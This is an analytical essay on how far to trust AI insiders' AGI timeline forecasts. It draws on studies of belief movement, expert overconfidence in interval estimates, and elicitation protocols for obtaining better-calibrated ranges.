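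In general, when a belief changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster's expected change is zero whatever *p* is, so this difference averages zero, and movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

Forecasts move too much for the certainty gained when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before it, and too little when people discount news or cling to their first impression. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved more than others' on one event tended to show the same pattern on other events, so the excess movement looks like a personal trait.

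This result also gives a reason to distrust a very smooth rise in confidence. Suppose an insider raises the chance of AGI by a fixed date from 50% to 95% in nine steps of five points. The total movement is 9 × 0.05², or 0.0225, while uncertainty falls by 0.2025, nine times as much. A forecaster learning from real evidence would usually have lowered the estimate at some points. A slow, steady decline is less suspicious, since each month without AGI should slightly lower the chance that it arrives by a fixed deadline.

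The same test can be applied to Hassabis's record, using AGI by January 2031 as the event. If his ranges were 80% intervals, his probabilities were about 98.6% in January 2025, 10% in January 2026, 77% in May and nearly 100% in October. These changes add up to a movement of 1.3. A rational forecaster's expected movement can't exceed their initial uncertainty, which was only 0.014 here, so the chance of one moving this much is at most about 1%. Choosing the date with his forecasts in view favors this result, but the mismatch is very large.

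If the ranges are treated as 50% intervals, the movement is about 0.65 against a starting uncertainty of 0.11. A rational forecaster would move that far at most one time in six. On the loosest reading, he gave AGI by the end of 2030 even odds in both Januaries and perhaps 60% in October, so he hardly moved. The record is therefore strong evidence against treating his ranges as firm, but it provides little evidence about whether his underlying beliefs were reasonable.

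### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a better series to examine because its members publish probabilities, definitions and reasons. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their medians, the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of AGI. It draws on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group reported that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

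| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models behind the *AI 2027* scenario, with allowance for their errors |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence of AI slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
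| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model and personal adjustments to it |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI programming |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing |

Newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecasts became during 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The Guardian and other outlets compared 2027 with the updated median, so part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics. Comparing an insider's "could be as early as" date with the same insider's later "probably by" date is a similar mistake.

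In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR's estimate contradicted that assumption. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

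August was also when the group had become "somewhat more confident." It had estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive from the length of tasks AI could complete, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Halstead, however, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

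The wide published intervals still accommodated the November surprise well. Lifland's August percentiles implied roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. In November he thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive during 2027. His odds therefore rose at least fourfold in three months, which is a big change but far smaller than the 900-fold change required by the firm reading of Hassabis's intervals. Lifland's August interval also covered 2027 from June onward.

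Some of the movement over the series may also reflect a change in the question. In August the authors decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Before that, they had been unclear about whether to account for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had already been ignoring the possibility. A forecaster comparing April with August can't tell how much of the shift came from this clarification.

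### What one series can show

The movement test needs more than a list of medians. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The project later turned these figures into rough medians of 2070 and 2050. The median moved twenty years, but the probability moved only ten percentage points, which squares to a movement of 0.01. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a perfectly rational forecaster if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. So a two-year shift means little unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with.

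A rough check on the AI Futures Project can use AGI by the end of 2029 as the event, with probabilities that fit Kokotajlo's medians: 60% in April 2025, 50% in August 2025, 45% in January 2026, 55% in April 2026 and 80% in November 2026. Only the August figure follows directly from what he published, and the others are guesses. The movement is 0.085, and uncertainty falls by 0.080, from 0.24 to 0.16. On these numbers, the forecasts moved almost exactly as much as they should have, though they looked erratic in the headlines. If the November figure were 90% instead, movement and the fall in uncertainty would still nearly match, at 0.145 and 0.150.

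That near match proves very little, though. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their statistical test only on collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 35 series like Kokotajlo's. A forecaster who starts at 50% and accumulates a movement above 2.69 in a single series is almost certainly moving too much to be rational. But a single series can't show that a forecaster moves too little, because a rational person may have received little news.

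Adding other AI forecasters provides fewer independent tests than there are forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) compares people who have given at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, most of them, including Amodei, moved their dates later, and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier. They were presumably reacting to much the same models and measurements, so their revisions are closer to one shared reaction than to many separate tests. The comparison is rough because its author had to guess how to convert several forecasts into 80% intervals and grouped together differing definitions of AGI.

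A series of forecasts can also balance overall while containing both overreactions and underreactions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. For AI forecasters, an impressive demonstration is often weak evidence about AGI, while a measured change in the pace of research may be strong evidence. Kokotajlo's April revision rested on both kinds of evidence. He had new measurements of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete was growing, but he also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

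Critics disagree about which error the November revisions contain. Mowshowitz thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, which would mean they had underreacted earlier and were now correcting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now going too far. Tadepalli called the updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and pointed to evidence for slower progress. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its latest models instead of an older one, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculated that these answers implied a labor speedup of only about 1.3 times, while his earlier analysis of Anthropic had used a speedup of seven times.

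The AI Futures Project moved its dates later when progress in 2025 fell short of its expectations, which is evidence against a fixed bias toward early dates. OpenAI published its survey about a week after the November revision, so the project has yet to show how much weight it gives the survey.

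## How often experts' intervals contain the true value

AGI can arrive only once, so evidence on how often experts' intervals are right has to come from other fields, where researchers have collected thousands of intervals and compared them with the true values. In most of these collections, far too many intervals miss the true value. Experts' 90% intervals often contain it only about half the time, and knowing more about the subject does little to help.

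### What expertise changes

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California San Diego and 43 information technology (IT) professionals from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the answer, and they were told to expect about four misses in 40. Each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

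Half the questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of the university's students who were graduate students. On these questions, the experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, which offset the advantage. If an expert's errors are half the size of a novice's and the expert's intervals are half as wide, their intervals will contain the true value equally often.

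On the other questions, which asked for amounts, the experts' intervals contained the true value somewhat more often than the novices' (43% against 36%). The experts' midpoints were again closer, but their intervals were no narrower. Most of the gap in hit rates came from students answering IT questions, where the true values averaged over 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that novices could not make their intervals wide enough for such large numbers, and expected that experts and novices would usually have equal hit rates. An earlier study of exchange-rate forecasts, which they review, also found equal hit rates, between 40% and 56%, but the professionals did not give narrower intervals than the novices. The evidence that experts have low hit rates is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give narrower intervals.

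The researchers also showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked how often each group had been right. The students guessed 75% for the experts and 48% for the novices. They overestimated the experts by 31 points but were fairly close on the novices.

This is probably the closest laboratory case to an AI insider giving a date for AGI. The IT professionals knew their industry well but did not make numerical estimates about it for a living and had not been getting feedback on their accuracy. Lab leaders similarly know the technology better than outsiders do but have had little chance to find out how accurate their AGI dates are. If the result carries over, an insider's midpoint deserves more weight than an outsider's, but the insider's range is no more likely than an outsider's to contain the date. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals estimated existing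 facts in private, after clear instructions about confidence. An insider in an interview has to predict a future event, which is harder, and gets no such instructions.

An expert's intervals can be more useful than a novice's even if both contain the true value equally often, because the expert's may be narrower. Suppose an expert gives an interval four years wide and a novice gives one ten years wide, and both need to be two and a half times as wide to contain the true value as often as claimed. After correction, the expert's interval is ten years wide and the novice's is 25.

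### Specialists, finance chiefs and economists

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues have spent decades collecting intervals from specialists advising on real problems, including flood defenses, toxic chemicals and a volcano on Montserrat. After some practice with probabilities, each specialist gave 90% intervals for the quantities the client needed and for test questions from the same field, whose answers the researchers could check.

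Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analyzed roughly 5,000 of these checked intervals and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions. Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, measured the size of the overconfidence by comparing the average error implied by the intervals with the average error the experts made, using 4,562 intervals from 203 experts on 27 panels. On average, the intervals were 54% as wide as they should have been. If errors were normally distributed, that would give a hit rate of about 63%, higher than the IT professionals' rate but well below 90%. The figure is rough because questions with large numerical answers dominate a panel's score.

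Panels also differed widely from the average. The worst gave intervals about a fifth as wide as they needed to be. Panels on city rents, option prices and building temperatures came close to the right width, and one on composite materials made its intervals slightly too wide.

Experts within a panel also differ in calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 530 experts in 49 newer studies. About three quarters failed a calibration test at the 5% level, meaning that a well-calibrated expert would score that badly less than 5% of the time. To test whether luck alone explained the differences between experts, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions.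 Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) also reports stable differences between individuals, in this case students, professional traders and investment bankers.

Some people are better at this than others, but it takes many answers to identify them because a single hit or miss is weak evidence of skill. In Lin and Wang's analysis, chance in how each quantity turned out accounted for about 70% of the variation in their measure, and differences between experts accounted for only about 13%.

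Senior executives did worse than the specialists. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed American chief financial officers (CFOs) every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 about the next year's return on the S&P 500. Each CFO gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. These 80% intervals contained the actual return 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, that share reached only 59%. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the CFOs gave an interval wider than 42.2 points.

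These more than 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same number. The 40 surveys also cover overlapping years, and several include the 2008 crash. In a calmer decade, the same intervals would have contained the true value more often. But comparing the intervals with historical returns also suggests they were too narrow, so bad luck can't be the whole explanation.

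In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual CFOs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. They found that the CFOs' intervals were far too narrow, but found no systematic lean toward high or low returns.

Professional economists are also overconfident. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that they showed little optimistic bias.

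Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, got milder results from the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). For forecasts of growth and inflation one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' own probabilities implied, so their ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ranges were if anything too wide. The inflation results were noisy enough to be consistent with good calibration at every horizon. The survey asks for probabilities of ranges such as 2.5% to 2.9%, and Del Negro found that the overprecision measured in the longer forecasts depends heavily on how the analyst turns those probabilities into a smooth distribution.

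The economists' ranges became more trustworthy as the date approached, but insiders' AGI ranges may not. An economist forecasting this year's growth already has official figures for part of the year, whereas a lab that thinks it is two years from AGI has no comparable partial data. The pattern also isn't general, since the CFOs' ten-year forecasts were less miscalibrated than their one-year ones.

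Some groups do much better. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* names expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters, who all get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. In another study that McKenzie and colleagues review, auditors who had received detailed training gave 98% intervals for account balances, and 93% of the intervals contained the true value. Feedback doesn't always eliminate overconfidence, though. The CFOs could check the stock index every year, and Boutros and colleagues found that they widened their intervals considerably after a miss, but the intervals were still too narrow overall. AI insiders get quick feedback on training runs and test scores, but almost none on their AGI dates until a predicted date passes.

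### Why the intervals come out too narrow

People may judge what is possible from the few cases they can remember. Even if those cases are a random sample, they will rarely include the extremes. The range from the smallest to the largest of *n* randomly chosen cases contains, on average, (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of all cases. If a manager remembers three similar projects that took 8, 11 and 14 months, and forecasts "8 to 14 months" for the next one, the forecast will be right about half the time. Reaching 90% takes 19 remembered cases, and no one forecasting AGI has that many comparable cases to draw on.

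Another common explanation for overly narrow intervals is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. If so, writing down a best guess first might be expected to make intervals miss more often. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave 42 general-knowledge questions to several groups. One group gave 95% intervals directly, and 43% of them contained the true value. Another group wrote a best guess followed by a plus-or-minus error, and 45% of the resulting intervals contained it. Writing the guess down did not make intervals miss more often, although the first group may also have had a guess in mind.

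Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they are missing information but don't know how to spread their probabilities to allow for it. An engineer might think the remaining work on a system will take three years, give or take one, if the list of unsolved problems is right. But errors in the list could shift that estimate by about two years either way. If the two sources of error are independent and these figures are standard deviations, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 years. An engineer who reports only the first source of error gives a range less than half as wide as it should be. AGI forecasts seem especially open to this mistake because so much of the disagreement is about which problems remain.

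Private information may add to this overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) used the public information available to economic forecasters to break down their forecast revisions, and traced their biases to excessive confidence in what they knew privately. If AI insiders are similar, they are most likely to overrate the evidence from unreleased models, which is also what makes them worth listening to.

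### When a narrow interval is a reasonable answer

These explanations leave out what the listener wants. In an earlier experiment, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. They then revealed the correct number, 159. Ninety percent of people preferred the first estimate, though only the second contained the correct number.

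Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy as the distance from the interval's midpoint to the true value, divided by the interval's width. Widening the interval improves that ratio but makes the estimate less useful. A listener can appreciate a precise answer immediately but has to wait for the outcome to learn whether it was right, which could take years with AGI.

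One of their groups was in a situation quite like a press interview. They told 44 University of Chicago students to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, using whatever precision felt comfortable, such as a single year, a decade or a century. The students' intervals contained the true value 55% of the time, or 46% excluding answers that covered the whole available range and so had to contain it.

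The students chose coarser units where they knew less, and across individual questions the width of an interval predicted the size of the error quite well, with a correlation of about 0.8. But finer answers contained the true value about as often as coarser ones. A fair starting assumption is that an insider's narrower range likewise indicates a smaller error but not a better chance of containing the true date. However, Yaniv and Foster compared answers to different questions, not one person's changing answers to the same question.

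The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that giving narrow intervals can be reasonable. A plumber who says "around ten" is more helpful than one who says "between eight and three," even if the second is almost sure to be right. They think people treat a researcher's request for a 90% interval as an ordinary question and give the answer that best balances being right against being useful. In their simulations, people with perfectly calibrated probabilities who answered this way gave intervals that missed the true value far too often, even when they valued informativeness only modestly. The theory also explains Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that the requested confidence level hardly affects the width of people's intervals.

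One objection is that participants had clear instructions, and McKenzie and colleagues even told theirs how many misses to expect. Dorst replies that most studies gave people no good reason to comply. People can earn payment for hits by giving enormous intervals, or payment for a hit rate of exactly 90% by giving nine extremely wide intervals and one extremely narrow one. A fairer rule penalizes each interval for its width and adds a penalty that grows with the size of any miss. If people stayed just as overprecise when paid under that rule, the defense would be much weaker.

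An interval that is too narrow misleads a listener who uses it as a probability, whether the expert was overconfident or trying to be helpful. Suppose an insurer promises to pay whenever a building project finishes outside the contractor's 90% interval, and sets aside money for one project in ten. If half the projects finish outside, the insurer will face five times as many claims as it planned for.

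The reason an interval is too narrow affects what the listener should do next. A speaker with sound beliefs who narrowed the interval to be more informative might give a better one if the question were worded differently. If the beliefs themselves are too narrow, rewording the question can't fully fix the problem. The evidence suggests that both happen. McKenzie and colleagues report that when researchers ask people how many of their own intervals were right, the answer usually falls between the requested level and the true hit rate, for experts as well as novices. For example, someone might give 90% intervals, expect 60% of them to be right, and find that 45% are. The wish to be informative could explain the drop from 90% to 60%, because the person knew about it, but not the further drop to 45%.

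### Turning hit rates into widening factors

How often a set of intervals contained the true value can be used to estimate how much wider they should have been. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around the intervals' midpoints. Half of them then fall within 0.674 standard deviations of the midpoint, and 90% within 1.645. So 90% intervals that contain the true value only 50% of the time should be 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times as wide. The same calculation works for any pair of percentages.

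The table applies it to the studies above. Where researchers also measured errors or widths directly, the last column gives the factor those measurements imply.

| Who gave the intervals | Stated probability | Hit rate | Factor with normal errors | Factor from errors or widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage questions (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | 44% | 2.8 | |
| Novices, percentage questions (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | 41% | 3.1 | |
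| General-knowledge group (Yaniv and Foster) | 95% | 43% | 3.5 | 17 (median person) |
| Technical specialists (Lin and Wang) | 90% | | | 1.9 |
| CFOs, all quarters (Ben-David and colleagues) | 80% | 36% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| CFOs, calmest quarters (Ben-David and colleagues) | 80% | 59% | 1.6 | |
| Economists, one to two years ahead (Liberty Street Economics) | Full distribution | | | 1.4 to 2 |

Apart from the 17, the factors lie between about 1.4 and 3.5. The two methods nearly agree for the CFOs but differ widely for general knowledge, where the errors were far from normally distributed. Some misses were huge, and an interval has to be very wide to cover them. Yaniv and Foster calculated how much each person would have had to widen every interval to be right 95% of the time, and everyone needed a factor of at least 5. If someone put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, a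 factor of 5 would widen that range to 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 would widen it to run from below zero to 740 million.

The factor of 17 is so high partly because the target was 95%. With 42 questions, each person could miss only two, so the intervals had to be widened enough to cover their third-worst answer. Lower targets need less widening, but still more than they would if errors were normally distributed. In the casual-conversation group, making every interval three times as wide would have raised the hit rate from 55% to about 80%, and five times as wide to about 88%. With normal errors, tripling the width would have been enough for 98%.

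Specialists make huge errors too. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. As more forecasts were added, their average percentage error did not converge, because still larger errors kept appearing. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports the same pattern across several fields and decades. Cooke's measure exaggerates the problem when the true value is close to zero, and it compares only best guesses with outcomes, ignoring the width of the experts' intervals. The results therefore don't show how much to widen an interval, but they are a reason to treat any widening factor that assumes normally distributed errors as a minimum when the interval is meant to contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

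### From many questions to a single event

A widening factor is an average over many questions and depends heavily on which ones are included. The intervals from Lin and Wang's panels needed anything from no widening to a factor of nearly 7. Someone who wants to correct an AGI forecast has to decide which panel AI insiders most resemble. The experts on rents and option prices, who did well, see new outcomes often. Panels on movable flood barriers and space debris were among the worst. AGI looks more like these topics, since the outcome is rare and experts seldom get to check their judgment. But Lin and Wang had no measure of how much feedback each panel received, so it is a guess that feedback explains why the panels differed.

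The factor could also be too large. Insiders follow their field's progress month by month, and few people answering general-knowledge questions have comparable information. If AGI arrives through steady improvement on things labs already measure, insiders' errors may be more like the economists' than the students'.

Every factor in the table also requires a stated probability, which insiders rarely give. The casual-conversation results suggest treating an unlabeled range as roughly a 50% interval, perhaps a little less. If so, a forecaster who wants a 50% interval can use the range as it is, and one who wants a 90% interval would need to make it at least 2.4 times as wide. Widening the range by 2.4 and still calling it a 50% interval would overcorrect.

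Arithmetic that works for percentages can also fail for waiting times. If someone expects a wait of one to three years, tripling the width around the midpoint gives a range from one year ago to five years ahead. Tripling the width on a logarithmic scale keeps the whole range in the future. It raises the ratio of the longest wait to the shortest from 3 to 27, so the range becomes four months to nine years. That upper end is four years later than the first method gives, and the calibration studies don't establish which scale suits AGI.

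Every question in these studies had an answer, such as a population or a stock return, so a wide enough interval would always have contained it. AGI, however, might never arrive, or governments might halt the work for decades. No multiple of "two to three years" covers the possibility that AGI never arrives, so a forecaster has to set aside some probability for that before widening the interval.

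## Asking an insider for a better interval

Widening factors adjust an interval already given, but a forecaster can get a better one if an insider will spend half an hour answering questions. Journalists usually ask when AGI will arrive and print the reply. An elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, takes longer. The questioner and the expert first agree on what would count as AGI. The expert then gives an early date and a late date in answer to separate questions, says how likely AGI is to arrive between them, lists what could make the dates wrong, and has a chance to revise.

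Researchers have tested most of these steps. Several help, usually only a little, and some of the best-known looked weaker when other researchers retested them.

### One range or two bounds

In 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for 80% intervals in two ways. Some gave a single range. Others answered two questions, giving one number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Both formats leave a 10% chance on each side, so they should produce the same interval. But the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the pairs of bounds 57%, according to Dorst and Mandelkern, philosophers who defend narrow intervals. If errors were normally distributed, the single ranges needed to be about 2.5 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time, and the pairs of bounds about 1.6 times.

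A likely reason is that people search their memory again for each question. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a related finding by Teigen and Jørgensen. The range was wider when one group gave only lower bounds and another gave only upper bounds than when each person gave both.

The advantage doesn't always appear. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. Their 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time in both formats. The separate bounds were 33°F apart on average, compared with 24°F in the other format, but a few extreme answers produced much of that difference.

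The confidence level matters too. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. The date by which an insider thinks AGI is 50% likely may therefore deserve more trust than the date by which the insider is 90% sure of it, and a questioner should ask for both.

### Letting the expert choose the confidence level

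In a standard three-point question, the questioner sets a confidence level, and the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) instead asked for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then added a fourth step in which the expert says how likely the true value is to fall within those limits.

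An insider might give a range of 2028 to 2034, a best guess of 2030, and 65% confidence that the range contains the true date. To turn this into an 80% interval, a forecaster can stretch each side away from the best guess. If errors are normally distributed, the factor is about 1.4, which gives a range from 2027 to 2035. This method is crude, but it starts from the insider's own confidence level, which a forecaster working from a press interview has to guess.

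Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried their four-step questions on 79 epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists in three studies. The experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time, much more often than those of most groups in earlier research. In the two studies relevant to the comparison with three-point questions, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations. Those two studies included only 58 experts, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to very large (0.04 to 1.18).

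The order of the steps seems to matter less than its advocates expected. They ask for the bounds first so that the expert won't anchor on a best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this on 550 people in three experiments, with three types of question in each. Best guesses were more accurate with the bounds first in all nine comparisons, but the difference was significant in only one. Average errors were 7% to 9% smaller, while the calibration of the intervals did not improve. The smaller errors are reason enough to ask for the bounds first, since doing so takes no extra effort. The experiments did not test letting people choose their own confidence level, the other feature of the four-step question.

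Winman, Hansson and Juslin extended that feature. In their method, which Haran and colleagues describe, a person rates the probability that a proposed interval contains the answer. The next interval is wider if the rating is below the target and narrower if it is above, and this continues until the two match. An insider who gives 2028 to 2031 as an 80% interval, then puts only 60% on AGI arriving in those years, would have to widen the range. The method reduced overprecision, but people went back to narrow intervals as soon as they returned to the ordinary format.

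### Spreading probability over every date

Haran and colleagues had people put a probability on every possible answer. Their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides the full range into bins, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. An insider's answers for AGI might look like this:

| When AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 5% |
| 2028 to 2029 | 30% |
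| 2030 to 2031 | 30% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 15% |
| 2036 to 2045 | 10% |
| 2046 or later, or never | 10% |

In an interview, this insider could honestly say "between 2028 and 2031", the four most likely years, which together hold 60% of the probability. The insider's 80% interval, with a 10% chance on either side, runs from spring 2028 to the end of 2045. A listener who mistook the quoted range for the 80% interval would miss the last 14 years of the actual one.

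In all three experiments, intervals built from bins contained the true value more often than 90% intervals that people gave directly.

| What people estimated | Participants | Hit rate, direct 90% intervals | Hit rate, 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's temperature in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's temperature in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| When US presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

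The third row, on the presidents, is the most informative because the intervals could be checked against 16 separate answers. In each temperature experiment, everyone was forecasting much the same weather and the actual temperatures fell within a ten-degree band, so one unusual week could have changed the hit rates a great deal. In the presidents experiment, the bins doubled the average width of the intervals, from 18 years to 36. The intervals' midpoints weren't significantly closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so people had become more cautious without knowing any more.

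The size of the bins also affects the width of the interval. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave narrower intervals than people who saw ten. They put probability on more bins, but not enough more to make up for the smaller size. An insider offered single years will probably give a narrower interval than one offered five-year blocks.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bins themselves produce the extra width. Someone who thinks a football team can't score 43 points may still put 2% on "43 points or more" because the box is there. So they measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, football fans guessed a team's score, and then some filled in bins, some gave a 90% interval and some did neither. All of them then said how likely their guess was to be within five points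 of the actual score, and chose between a sure 20 cents and 40 cents if it was.

Hu and Simmons expected the bins to lower people's confidence. In ten preregistered studies, filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident in their original guess, apparently because allocating the probabilities reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons also could not replicate Haran and colleagues' finding that people gave wider ordinary intervals after practicing with bins. Haran's own dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, had found that this benefit carried over only in some conditions.

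Both sets of findings can be true. An insider might produce a sensibly wide distribution and still end up more confident than ever that AGI will come in 2029. A forecaster who wants the distribution can still use bins, because the intervals they produce contain the truth more often. But the insider may have put some probability on late dates only because the form listed them, so it is worth asking whether they would bet at those odds. Hu and Simmons found that the width of people's 90% intervals was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their guess (a correlation of −0.05), while direct ratings of confidence predicted it somewhat better (0.28).

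### Several experts and questions with known answers

Groups can correct some errors that one person will miss. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) begins with a deliberately diverse group. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes how each expert first studies the problem alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator combines the estimates, shows people how theirs compare and leads a discussion. Everyone then makes a second anonymous estimate, and the facilitator averages those. The first private round stops a senior person's number from becoming everyone's starting point, and the second lets people change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues.

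Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. Averaging alone would explain much of the groups' advantage. The benefit could be smaller at an AI lab, since colleagues who see the same training runs may share the same mistake, and discussion could make them more confident in it. A lab that tried IDEA would do well to include people who buy chips, test products with customers or work on safety, alongside those who train the models.

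Cooke's method, which produced the specialist intervals that Lin and Bier analyzed, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Experts typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. If an expert is calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would stray from this pattern at least as far as the actual expert did. The analyst multiplies it by an informativeness score, which rises as the expert's ranges get narrower, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. An expert can't gain much by giving very narrow ranges, because a few extra misses sharply reduce the calibration score.

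In their 2020 review of 49 studies, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared this with averaging the experts' best guesses. The median of the weighted distributions was a 65% improvement, and the median of equally weighted distributions was a 46% improvement, so most of the gain came from asking for full distributions rather than from weighting them. Hemming and colleagues have since shown how to add such weights to IDEA. But no protocol has become the standard. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five of them for healthcare decisions, a field that had no prescriptive guidance on which to use.

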